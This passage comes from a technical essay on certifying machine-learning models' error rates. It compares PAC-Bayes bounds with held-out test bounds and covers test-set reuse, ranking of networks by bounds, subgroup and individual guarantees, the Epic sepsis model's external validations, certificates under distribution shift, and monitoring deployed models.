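Later work has not overturned the finding. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared published PAC-Bayes bounds that use learned priors with the Chernoff bounds that a test on the same certifying cases would give. They appear to have used the published test errors as the test results. At 96.5% confidence, the test bound was lower in 13 of 14 comparisons. For a convolutional network on the MNIST digits, the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55% and the test bound was 1.20%. On Spambase, a small set of emails, the bounds were 14.0% and 9.4%. The exception was a data set on electricity prices, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the test bound was 22.9%. The exact binomial formula would lower the test bound to about 22.7%, which is still above the PAC-Bayes bound.

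According to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025), it is still unknown whether the ln(2√n) term can be removed when training produces a single model. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (November 2026) again described the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train-test split.

The difference is larger for bounds on unmodified networks. Bazinet and colleagues certified a ResNet-18 that misclassified 5.8% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At their 99% confidence level, the exact upper limit from those images is about 6.4%, while their tightest bound was 17.4%. The 6.4% limit is valid only if nobody used the test images to choose the network or its settings.

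### Certifying control policies from 100 runs

Test data can come from running a network in a simulator as well as from labelled pictures. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) produced certificates for networks that control simulated robots. They trained policies to choose the movements of five robots, including a humanoid and a one-legged hopper. They then froze each policy, ran it for 100 episodes to compute the bound, and ran it for another 100 to check the result.

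Tasdighi and colleagues divide the data from the first set of episodes into as many as six portions. They use the first portion to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss of an initial predictor. They use each later portion to train a better predictor and to bound only how much its loss exceeds a fraction of the previous predictor's loss. This difference is usually small and varies little, so a few cases can be enough to bound it tightly. They call it "excess loss", but it is relative to an earlier predictor rather than the best possible one. On the humanoid, the bound with six portions was about as tight as simpler PAC-Bayes bounds with twice the data. For well-trained policies, the correlation between the bounds and the test errors was above 0.9 on almost all the robots.

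The predictor estimates the policy's return, a discounted total of its rewards. The certificate bounds the squared error of that estimate with 97.5% confidence, but it does not bound how often the robot falls. If a policy made the robot fall immediately in every episode, its return would be easy to predict, so the certified error could be very low.

Counting falls would answer the safety question more directly. If a robot completed 100 independent episodes without a fall, the exact upper limit on its fall rate at 97.5% confidence would be 3.6% per episode. Counting also avoids a problem with the PAC-Bayes version, which assumes independent data even though successive moments in an episode are closely related. Tasdighi and colleagues thin out the data to reduce this dependence. They test one training algorithm in one physics simulator and name tests on a physical robot as the next step.

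### The cost of holding data out

Advocates of bounds computed from training data often argue that test sets waste data. García-Pérez and colleagues say that one advantage of PAC-Bayes certificates is that they avoid a train-test split, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that developers typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing.

When labels are plentiful, holding out test data takes little away from training, because the number of test cases needed does not depend on the size of the model or the training set. A developer with a million labelled cases can hold back 10,000, or 1%. If the model is wrong on 3% of them, the exact upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is 3.3%. Using those cases for training instead would rarely improve the model noticeably.

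With only 200 labelled cases, holding back 70 for testing is a real loss of training data. If the model gets all 70 right, the upper limit on its error rate is 4.2%. A PAC-Bayes bound could use all 200 cases, but even with no training errors it would beat 4.2% only if the KL divergence were below about 2.2. This would require a prior that gives accurate models a probability of at least 11% before seeing any data, which is plausible for a small adjustment to a good existing model but very unlikely for a network trained from scratch.

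After a successful test, a developer may want to retrain on all the data. The certificate does not cover the new model, even though it is probably better. The disagreement method can extend the certificate to that model, but with a higher bound.

Refitting saves labels but takes more computation. Suppose training a network costs $100,000 and a specialist charges $20 to label a scan. Two full refits would cost as much as labelling 10,000 test scans, not counting any runs to tune the noise scale. If training costs $10, as it might for a small model, refitting is much cheaper than labelling a test set. PAC-Bayes certificates also take computation. García-Pérez and colleagues drew 150,000 sets of weights to estimate the training risk of each randomised network. Tasdighi and colleagues needed about five days on one graphics card to fit all their predictors and bounds, although collecting the episodes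 took only about 20 minutes for each level of training.

### Using a test set more than once

A test bound assumes that the choice of model did not depend on the test cases. Foong and colleagues point out that even trying several ways of splitting the data strictly requires a union bound. For a fixed list of M candidates, the tester can certify each at δ/M. Repeated testing is harder to correct for when developers use each result to design the next model, because there is no fixed list.

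In an extreme example, the labels in a yes-or-no task are coin tosses, so every model has a true error rate of 50%. A developer creates 1,000 models that guess at random and has each one scored on the same 1,000 test cases. The developer then reverses the answers of every model that scored below half and lets all 1,000 vote. The vote will be wrong on only about 21% of the test cases. The exact limit would certify a risk of at most about 23%, but the true risk is still 50%. The scores alone gave the developer enough information about the labels to produce this result, without seeing any labels or training on the test set.

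Reusing held-out data widens the error margin more when each result gives the developer more information. A score on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so after ten scores the developer's next model could be any of 1,001¹⁰ possibilities. A union bound over all of them raises the Hoeffding margin from 3.9 percentage points to 19. If the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 2¹⁰ possibilities, and the margin is 7.0 points.

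The tester can reduce the margin further by stopping at the first pass. Every earlier answer is then "fail", which the developer could have predicted, so the sequence of models is effectively a fixed list. For up to eleven models, the margin is 5.2 points. An outside tester can therefore reuse a private test set several times if it limits the feedback and counts every attempt. Using fresh cases for each attempt removes the models' dependence on the test data, although the chance that at least one certificate is wrong still grows with the number of certificates.

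Anyone can use a public test set any number of times. Developers around the world have scored models on CIFAR-10 for years, and nobody can count the attempts. If a model was trained on a large collection of internet data, its training data may also include the test cases.

### The three methods compared

| | Refitting bound | Training-data bound | Held-out test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Excess risk | Total risk, often of a randomised or compressed model | Total risk of the model tested |
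| Data needed | Training inputs and outcomes | Training cases, often with some reserved for the prior or for certification | Fresh labelled cases, about 3/p with no errors at 95% confidence |
| Access needed | The training data and the ability to rerun training | The weights, the training data and proof of how the developer chose the prior | The model's predictions |
| Main assumptions | Independent noise, exact training and control of the pilot error; for new inputs, also conditions on the model class and the inputs | Independent cases, a bounded loss and a prior that does not depend on the certifying cases | Independent cases from the population of use, and a model chosen without them |
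| Typical tightness | Loose: 88 to 167 for a true excess risk of 9 in the blood-pressure example | Varies: 2.8% for a test error of 2.0% on MNIST, but 17.4% for 5.8% on CIFAR-10 | Tight: 6.4% for the same CIFAR-10 network |

Refitting is the only one of the three methods that targets excess risk, but a test bound on total risk also limits excess risk when losses cannot be negative. In the blood-pressure example, the total risk was 109. If the model has the same average squared error on 1,000 new patients and its errors are normally distributed, the 95% limit on total risk is about 118. Excess risk is therefore also limited to about 118, which is lower than the 167 from refitting when the analyst has to find the radius from the data, but higher than the 88 when the analyst somehow knows the radius.

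## What a loose bound tells its users

The refitting bound of 167 in the blood-pressure example is correct, but a hospital that saw only this number might dismiss a model whose true excess risk is 9.

### High bounds and bad models

A low upper bound supports using a model, because the risk can be higher than the bound only if the bound has failed. A high bound is much weaker evidence against a model, because the stated probability limits how often a bound is too low, but nothing limits how often or by how much it is too high. For example, a procedure that reports 100% for every model is never wrong. Than and Phan computed a bound of 81% for a simple news-topic classifier that was wrong on only 2.5% of test items.

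A held-out test is more informative when a model fails, because the error count also gives a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose a regulator wants an error rate of at most 10%. Three errors in 50 cases and 130 errors in 1,000 cases both give an upper limit of about 15% at 95% confidence, so both models fail. The lower limits, also at 95%, are 1.7% for the first model and 11.3% for the second. The first model needs a larger test, while there is strong evidence that the second model's error rate exceeds 10%.

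A reviewer who sees a high risk bound computed from training data can rarely tell whether the model is poor or the bound is loose. The PAC-Bayes inequality gives both a lower and an upper limit on the risk, which in the earlier worked example are 0.4% and 5.7%. But the lower limit can never be above the training error, which is often near zero for deep networks. The lower limit is then near zero too, even for a network that has only memorised its data.

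A method that gives loose bounds imposes a stricter standard than the stated one. Bazinet and colleagues' best bound for an unmodified network was about 12 percentage points above its test error. If a method always added that much, a model would need a test error of about 3% or less to meet a regulator's limit of 15%.

### Looseness that more data can cure

Whether more data would tighten a bound depends on where the looseness comes from. Sampling error is the easiest part to reduce. It usually shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many cases halve it. More data can also offset a constant factor in front of such a term, but offsetting a factor of 4 takes 16 times as much data.

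In the random-design refitting bound, the factor 4c multiplies the wild optimism, which is an estimate of the excess risk itself. Even if the wild optimism exactly equalled the excess risk and every other term vanished, the bound would still be 4c times the excess risk. Collecting more cases does not reduce this factor, because the density ratio c is a property of the population.

Than and Phan point out that the margin in their general bound does not fall to zero as data accumulate if the number of regions stays fixed. With their settings and 200 equally common regions, one term alone keeps the margin above 9 points, however large the training set. The margin can shrink if the number of regions grows with the data, but at their suggested rate of n^(−1/4), halving the margin takes 16 times as many cases.

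Complexity terms can even grow with the data. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reports that some measures based on the size of a network's weights increased with more training data, while the error on new cases generally fell. Compression causes another problem, which *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) identifies in the tight PAC-Bayes bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published for compressed image classifiers in 2022. The KL term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, so its contribution per case shrank, but the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error. More data would therefore tighten the bound on the compressed network without removing the errors that compression had added.

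A developer can help a reviewer separate the causes of a loose bound by reporting each of its terms and by computing the bound on a quarter of the data and on all of it. If the margin roughly halves with the full data, sampling error probably dominates. If it barely changes, collecting more cases is unlikely to help.

### Comparing two bounds

A loose upper bound on error could still help a reviewer choose between models if better models had smaller upper bounds, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they do. If model A has an upper bound of 12% and model B has one of 15%, their true error rates could be 11% and 4%. To conclude that A is better, a reviewer needs A's upper bound to be below a lower bound for B.

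Ranking networks by their bounds can mislead, as Than and Phan's 30 ImageNet networks show. With randomly placed regions, the vision transformer ViT L 16 V1 has the lowest bound, 40.1%, but it is wrong on 20.3% of test images and ranks 19th of the 30 in accuracy. The most accurate network, a version of RegNet Y 128GF, is wrong on 11.8% and has a bound of 42.2%. Because the margin is the same for every network, the bounds rank the networks exactly as their training errors do, and both have a correlation of 0.79 with test error. Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.99 for their general bound, but they estimated its main term from the labelled validation images. That term also has a correlation of 0.79 when it is estimated from the training images.

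The choice of formula can also reverse the order. Take the randomised network from the PAC-Bayes example, with a training error of 2% and a KL of 1,000 on 60,000 cases, and compare it with a simpler one that has a training error of 8% and a KL of 51:

| | First network | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion of the kl | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Pinsker's inequality | 11.2% | 10.2% |

Both rows use the same data and networks. García-Pérez and colleagues show that how much each simplified formula loosens the bound depends on the training error and the KL, so the effect can be much larger for one network than for another.

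Comparing two models directly on the same labelled cases is better than comparing their separate bounds. Suppose model A is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and model B on 70. At 95% confidence, A's upper limit is 6.3% and B's lower limit is 5.7%, so the separate limits don't show which model is more accurate. But if both models are wrong on 40 of the same cases, then A alone is wrong on 10 and B alone on 30. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to A would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

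### Large studies of ranking

Bounds might still rank networks well in practice, although they don't guarantee the correct order. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and tested over 40 measures, many of them taken from bounds. Their main set contained 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, covering three choices for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained the networks to roughly the same training loss so that differences in fit to the training data would not drive the results.

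They scored each measure by how well it ranked networks by the gap between test and training error. The score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data, so the gap was close to the test error itself.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
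| Spectral bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | 23% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 65% |
| Path norm, based on products of weights along paths through the network | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sharpness, based on how small a change in the weights raises the training error | 0.48 | 74% |
| The true gap plus random noise of about 2 points | 0.71 | 86% |

Someone who always chose the network with the lower spectral bound would have been wrong about three times in four. Even the positive scores need careful interpretation, because a measure based only on a network's depth, with random guesses otherwise, would score 0.36, higher than the PAC-Bayes bound's score. When Jiang and colleagues varied one setting at a time and averaged the results, the depth-only measure scored 0.11 and the PAC-Bayes bound 0.36, so the bound contains some information beyond depth.

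Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages can hide failures. They compared 24 measures in 1.6 million rankings, using pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. For every measure, they found at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction with every random seed. Most measures handled changes in training-set size well but did much worse with changes in depth and width. Some had low error in 90% of settings, but their worst settings still matter because a reviewer comparing two networks usually doesn't know whether they fall in the other 10%.

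Zhang and Louis found newer examples with ResNet-50 networks trained on small pictures of clothing. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the path norm was around 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.01. Reducing the rate to 0.001 raised the norm to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, although test error barely changed. A PAC-Bayes measure was much steadier, but its values were nearly identical for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

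For networks whose predictions do not depend on the overall scale of their weights, a change to the training schedule can provably inflate the weights without altering any prediction. A measure based on the size of the weights then rises. If a regulator ranked products by such a measure, a developer could presumably improve a product's position by rescaling its weights.

One objection is that a measure should respond to the training algorithm, because the algorithm can affect how well a network predicts. Zhang and Louis agree, but argue that the measure should change only when the predictions or the test error do. They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on how likely random weights are to reproduce the training labels. It ranked the three data sets correctly and was close to the actual errors in two-class versions of the tasks. However, the bound doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so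 a hospital can't use it to choose between a well-trained and a badly trained network with the same architecture and data.

### Why some looseness is unavoidable

Better mathematics can't remove all of this looseness. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the model class is large compared with the data, no bound computed only from the training set, the trained model and the class can always be tight. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training cases, any such estimate misses the true risk by about 1/8 or more for a large share of combinations of training algorithm and population.

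Suppose, for example, that a task consists of 1,000 equally common images with yes-or-no labels, and a network labels all 500 of its training images correctly. If the labels of the other 500 images follow the network's pattern, its error rate on the whole task is zero. If they are unrelated to that pattern, the network gets about half of them wrong, and its error rate is about 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any number computed from them is also the same. A bound that covers the second case must be at least 25%, which is 25 points too high in the first. An estimate halfway between is off by 12.5 points in either case, which is the eighth in the theorem.

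A PAC-Bayes bound can still be tight for a particular network. If the prior strongly favoured that network before anyone saw the labels, its fit to them is informative, because a network chosen in advance would match 500 arbitrary labels with a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The bound is loose for networks that the prior did not favour. Gastpar and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that any specific bound is loose for a specific algorithm and population. They also accept that other researchers may reasonably dispute how far it applies to published bounds. The theorem does not cover held-out tests, because they use additional data.

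Knowing the training algorithm helps only partly. The same paper proves that, in such settings, an algorithm that learns certain problems well cannot have a bound that is tight for every population. In an artificial task with 11 labels, any estimate is off by 45 points or more at least 40% of the time. The result is relevant to at least some neural networks, because they can learn the two-label version of this task.

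The follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), also shows that tight bounds do exist for algorithms that are sufficiently stable, meaning roughly that removing several training cases barely changes the trained model's loss. This suggests a more promising route than looking for a universal formula, but someone would have to show that a given network's training is stable enough on the population where people will use it.

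### How people respond to stated uncertainty

A bound also has to be useful to its readers. Some experts worry that stating uncertainty makes people distrust a number or its source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, using words or numerical ranges to express uncertainty about subjects that included climate change and immigration. Readers' prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

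*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Adding a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in its source. If reviewers of AI models respond similarly, a developer would lose little trust by showing the uncertainty.

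These experiments concerned public statistics rather than bounds on a model's risk, so applying their findings to certificates is an inference. A certificate also gives only an upper limit, whereas a range has two ends, so a reader may take "at most 17.4%" as an estimate of 17.4%. Giving the test result alongside it would reduce this danger. More importantly, the experiments measured trust rather than whether people made better decisions, and a reviewer can trust a number too little or too much.

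Trusting a network too little can do harm if the alternative is worse. Suppose a hospital's current method is wrong on 15% of cases, and a network would be wrong on 6% but has an error bound of 17%. If the hospital rejects the network because 17 is more than 15, it is comparing a worst-case limit for the network with an estimate for its current method, and it will make 90 more errors per 1,000 patients.

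Too much trust is likelier when a bound is low and looks precise. Than and Phan report bounds to three decimal places, although their theorem cannot be correct as stated. The stated confidence doesn't cover failures of this kind. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that some assumption behind a certificate is false, in which case the bound might always be wrong. With δ = 5%, the overall chance of a wrong bound could be as high as

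20% + 80% × 5% = 24%

Reducing δ to 0.1% lowers this only to 20.1%. At that point, checking the assumptions is worth far more than increasing the confidence level.

### A second check on a test result

The best reason to keep a loose bound is that it can still hold when a test result is unreliable. A developer may have tuned a network on the test cases without admitting it, or the training data may have included them. A valid 17% bound on the error rate, computed from the training data, would still hold even if the reported test error of 3% were worthless. A bound can also reveal a fault. If a fresh test shows that the error rate is at least 20% and the certificate limits it to 17%, at least one of them is wrong, perhaps because the training and test cases come from different populations.

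A loose upper bound is poorly suited to catching the most common problem, a test error rate that is misleadingly low. A bound of 17% is consistent with a reported error rate of 3%, 1% or zero, so it can't reveal that any of them is wrong. The certificate and the test also aren't always independent, because a certificate computed from public data may suffer from the same data leak as the test.

A small test on new data is often a better safeguard than a loose bound. Suppose an outside reviewer labelled 70 new images for the CIFAR-10 network whose error rate Bazinet and colleagues bounded at 17.4%, and the network got four wrong, close to its known error rate. The exact upper limit at the same 99% confidence would be 15.7%. The loose bound is most useful when there are enough older cases to compute it but even 70 reliable new labels are hard to get, as may happen with a rare disease.

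## Subgroups and changed conditions

Even a tight and valid certificate bounds only an average over one population. It doesn't show how errors are distributed within that population, and it doesn't apply to a different one.

### High error rates in small groups

Suppose a network that reads scans is wrong on 3% of patients. If 5% of the patients have a condition that raises its error rate to 40%, those patients contribute only 5% × 40% = 2 percentage points to the total, and the error rate for everyone else is about 1%. A hospital that saw only a certificate of 4% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

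A bound on the average error rate limits the rate in a group, but only weakly. If the overall rate is at most B, a group that makes up a share s of the population has a rate of at most B/s, because the group's errors can't exceed the total. With B = 4% and s = 5%, the limit is 80%.

Testing the group directly is better, but only cases from the group count toward its limit. A random test set of 1,000 patients contains about 50 from a 5% group. If the network gets all 50 right, the exact binomial upper limit on the group's error rate is still 5.8% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 group cases without an error, or about 6,000 patients if the tester samples at random. Deliberately including more patients from the group reduces that total, but the tester must then reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

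If the tester certifies 20 groups at once, the union bound raises the limit for a group with 50 cases and no errors from 5.8% to 11.3%. Someone also has to name the groups before seeing the results, because a developer who searches the results for groups with few errors will find some by chance. A group that nobody thought to name will still go untested.

### Guarantees for individuals

Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like themselves. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome. In its example, a doctor tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.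 An individual guarantee would require the ranges to be right for 95% of patients with each combination of age, family history and symptoms.

Standard methods achieve the overall guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the population. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that no useful method can do the same for each individual when the inputs are continuous, because its ranges would need infinite average length at almost every input.

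A bound on a model's expected loss for one patient faces the same obstacle, because that loss is an average over patients with identical records. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) cites several impossibility results for averages of this kind. With continuous measurements, no two records match exactly, so the data contain at most one outcome for each. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. It might have a 10% chance of being wrong for every patient, or it might always fail for one patient in ten, scattered without any pattern, and always be right for the rest. The data would look the same either way. Any patient could be one for whom the model always fails, so a 95% upper limit on the error rate that was valid for each patient would have to be 100% at least 95% of the time.

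Assuming that similar patients have similar risks would help, but that assumption needs justification. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts continuous inputs with inputs that take only a few values, such as combinations of sex and age band. Each combination is then an ordinary group with many cases.

Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A stricter overall guarantee is enough to provide this, because if at most 0.5% of all ranges are wrong, at most 5% can be wrong in any tenth of the population. The resulting ranges are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated patients. A useful guarantee becomes possible for a restricted set of groups, such as patients within a certain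 distance of one another, and how wide the ranges must be depends on how complex that set is.

### The Epic sepsis model

Any certificate, including a random-design refitting bound, stops applying when a model moves to a different population. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented medical example of how much performance can change. Epic Systems, a US health-records company, released it in 2018 to score hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, and the published figures are accuracy estimates, not certificates, but the same problem applies to a deep network's certificate.

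The usual measure for such models is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (University of Michigan, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

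Epic and the Michigan team used different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. His team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong but measured something less useful to hospitals. A valid certificate under Epic's definition could therefore have misled a hospital that cared about the Michigan team's definition.

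Performance also varies under the same definition. Patel and colleagues include a study of nine hospitals in which the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Each hospital's confidence interval stays within about 0.02 of its estimate, so chance explains little of this range. Their pooled estimate for the model is 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that doesn't overlap Epic's.

Epic released a second version in 2022, based on decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at all four. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases still varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, and 74% to 87% of alerts at those thresholds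 were false. At Michigan, the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they arose in the first hour, before a blood count the model needs was available. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### A certificate that allows for shift

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the highest average loss over all populations within a chosen distance of the old one. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no cases in common. If p and q are the two densities, then

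H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)²

The certificate needs the mean loss μ and variance V in the old population, the largest possible loss M, and the chosen distance ρ. As long as ρ is not too large, the average loss in the new population is at most

μ + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √V + ρ²(2 − ρ²) × [M − μ − V/(M − μ)]

The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The Hellinger distance fixes the angle between the two vectors, which limits how much the average loss can differ. The internal structure of the model doesn't matter, so the method works for large networks and for the 0–1 loss. With that loss and an old error rate ε, the formula reduces to

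sin²( arcsin √ε + arccos(1 − ρ²) )

For a model with an old error rate of 3%, the limits are:

| Chosen distance ρ | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 0.2 | 19.5% |
| 0.3 | 32.0% |

A modest change in the population can produce a distance of 0.1. In the scan example, if the group with a 40% error rate grows from 5% to 13% of patients and nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.1 and the overall error rate rises from 3% to 6.1%. The certificate's limit is higher, at 9.6%, because it also covers changes that add only cases the network gets wrong. For the 0–1 loss, this limit cannot be reduced, since some population at the chosen distance always reaches it. But a hospital that knows that only the group's share will change can use the group error rates directly and get a much lower figure.

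The old error rate must also be estimated from data. With the earlier exact limit of 4.05% for 30 errors in 1,000 test cases, the formula gives 11.4% at a distance of 0.1. Weber and colleagues use looser limits on the mean and variance that apply to any bounded loss, which give about 16%. Their printed formula for finite samples seems to omit a term, because at distance zero it reduces to the observed average loss with no allowance for chance. Inserting the separate limits from their appendix into the main theorem avoids this problem.

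Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for image and language networks, including EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet. To check how tight the certificates were, they randomly changed the mix of classes 100,000 times for CIFAR-10 and a set of Yelp reviews. The certificates held but were clearly higher than the actual errors, partly because random changes rarely come close to the worst case.

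The certificate was much tighter on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the new data. As the share of new digits increased, the certificate stayed close to the actual error rate. This test favours the method, because a network that is always right on the old digits and always wrong on the new ones is exactly the worst case.

Later certificates mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must move to turn one population into the other. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a limit on this distance with a verified limit on how quickly the network's loss can change with its inputs. This can suit small changes to every image, such as those caused by a slightly different scanner, which may count as an entirely new population under the Hellinger distance. However, the limit on the loss depends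 on the network and can be very loose. In Weber and colleagues' comparison on small networks, two older Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while theirs hardly changed.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) also gives worst-case bounds for deep networks under Wasserstein shift. The distance needed to cover sampling error alone, meaning the difference between a sample of N cases and its population, shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d) for d inputs. With 20 inputs, halving that distance would take about a million times as many cases. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) treats shift as a disturbance added to the inputs of a recurrent network, which processes data in sequence. Its bound requires a limit on the size of the disturbance, so the user again has to supply a number describing future conditions.

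### Choosing the distance

Data from the old population cannot show how different the next one will be. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, illustrates this with a world that alternates between calm and crisis. The change in a model's risk is the change in the share of crisis cases multiplied by the difference between its crisis risk and its calm risk. If a hospital model is wrong on 2% of patients in normal weeks and 20% during epidemics, an increase in epidemic cases from 5% to 30% of the total raises its error rate by 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 percentage points. Past data can supply the 18-point difference between the error rates, but not the future share of epidemic cases.

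Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of global stock indices. A penalty calculated with the actual future share of crisis periods had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's change in performance. The correlation was not significant when Poudel estimated the penalty from the training period alone.

Unlabelled cases from the new hospital help only if the change is visible in the inputs. Even then, estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data is largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) constructs two populations with identical inputs but different error rates, so distinguishing them requires labelled cases. A new strain of a disease could have this effect if it changed what familiar symptoms meant.

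*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that many methods choose the distance heuristically or even arbitrarily. Its own procedure orders the training cases by similarity, holds out those at each extreme, and picks the distance that works best on the held-out cases. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead picks a distance according to how often the resulting bound holds on fixed batches of data. Both procedures are more principled than guessing, but they can account only for the kinds of variation in their data.

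Results from many sites give a better justification. Suppose a developer has measured a model's error rate accurately at 19 hospitals, and the next hospital is effectively a random draw from the same group. The chance that it has the highest error rate of all 20 is one in 20, so the highest rate among the first 19 is a valid 95% upper limit for the new one. This method doesn't require a distance, but its sample size is the number of hospitals. The nine hospitals in the sepsis study would support only 90% confidence that a tenth would do no worse than 0.54, despite their hundreds of thousands of patients.

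The most direct solution is to label cases from the new population. Göring and colleagues did this with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test images. They used labelled ImageNet-V2 images to build and certify a separate classifier, with a bound of 43.0% for an error rate of 37.5%. That gap is 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 on the original ImageNet images. They describe this result as extending their certificate to distribution shift, although nothing carried over from the old certificate. They attribute the wider gap to the harder setting, but the smaller number of test images, about 2,000 instead of 10,000, is enough to explain most of the difference.

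Patel and colleagues recommend testing models locally before use, as do Wong and colleagues. If a hospital can label a few hundred of its own cases, it can get a risk limit for its own patients without having to justify an assumption about how much they differ from the population the model was originally tested on.

### Monitoring after release

A local test goes out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change, so the hospital has to keep checking the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains a monitoring method that Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed. As labelled cases arrive, the monitor updates a lower confidence limit on the model's average loss since release, and it raises an alarm when that limit exceeds an acceptable level. The limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so checking it every day doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm.

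The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed problems, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore treats faster detection as a separate goal. According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), safety assurances remain limited when the shift is unpredictable, and stronger ones would require assumptions such as a limit on how fast the shift grows.

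Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 3% to 6% on the day a new hospital starts using it. The hospital treats 1,000 patients a week and labels 100 of them at random. A sequential test designed for exactly this change, with a 5% false-alarm probability, needs about 250 labelled cases on average, which take two and a half weeks to collect. If the outcome is readmission within a month, each label also arrives about a month late, so the model will have made about 200 more errors than expected by the time of the alarm.

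Detection can take much longer if the change comes later. Suppose a model has a 3% error rate for a year, and then the rate doubles. If the monitor raises an alarm when the average error rate since release reaches 4%, that takes another 26 weeks, even without any allowance for chance. Monitoring only a recent window avoids diluting the change with older data, but a short window contains fewer labels and so gives noisier estimates.

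Monitoring the inputs is faster because it doesn't require labels. It can detect a new scanner or an older group of patients on the first day, but it may raise alarms about harmless changes and miss harmful ones that affect only the outcomes. Its alarms are best used as a reason to label more cases quickly.

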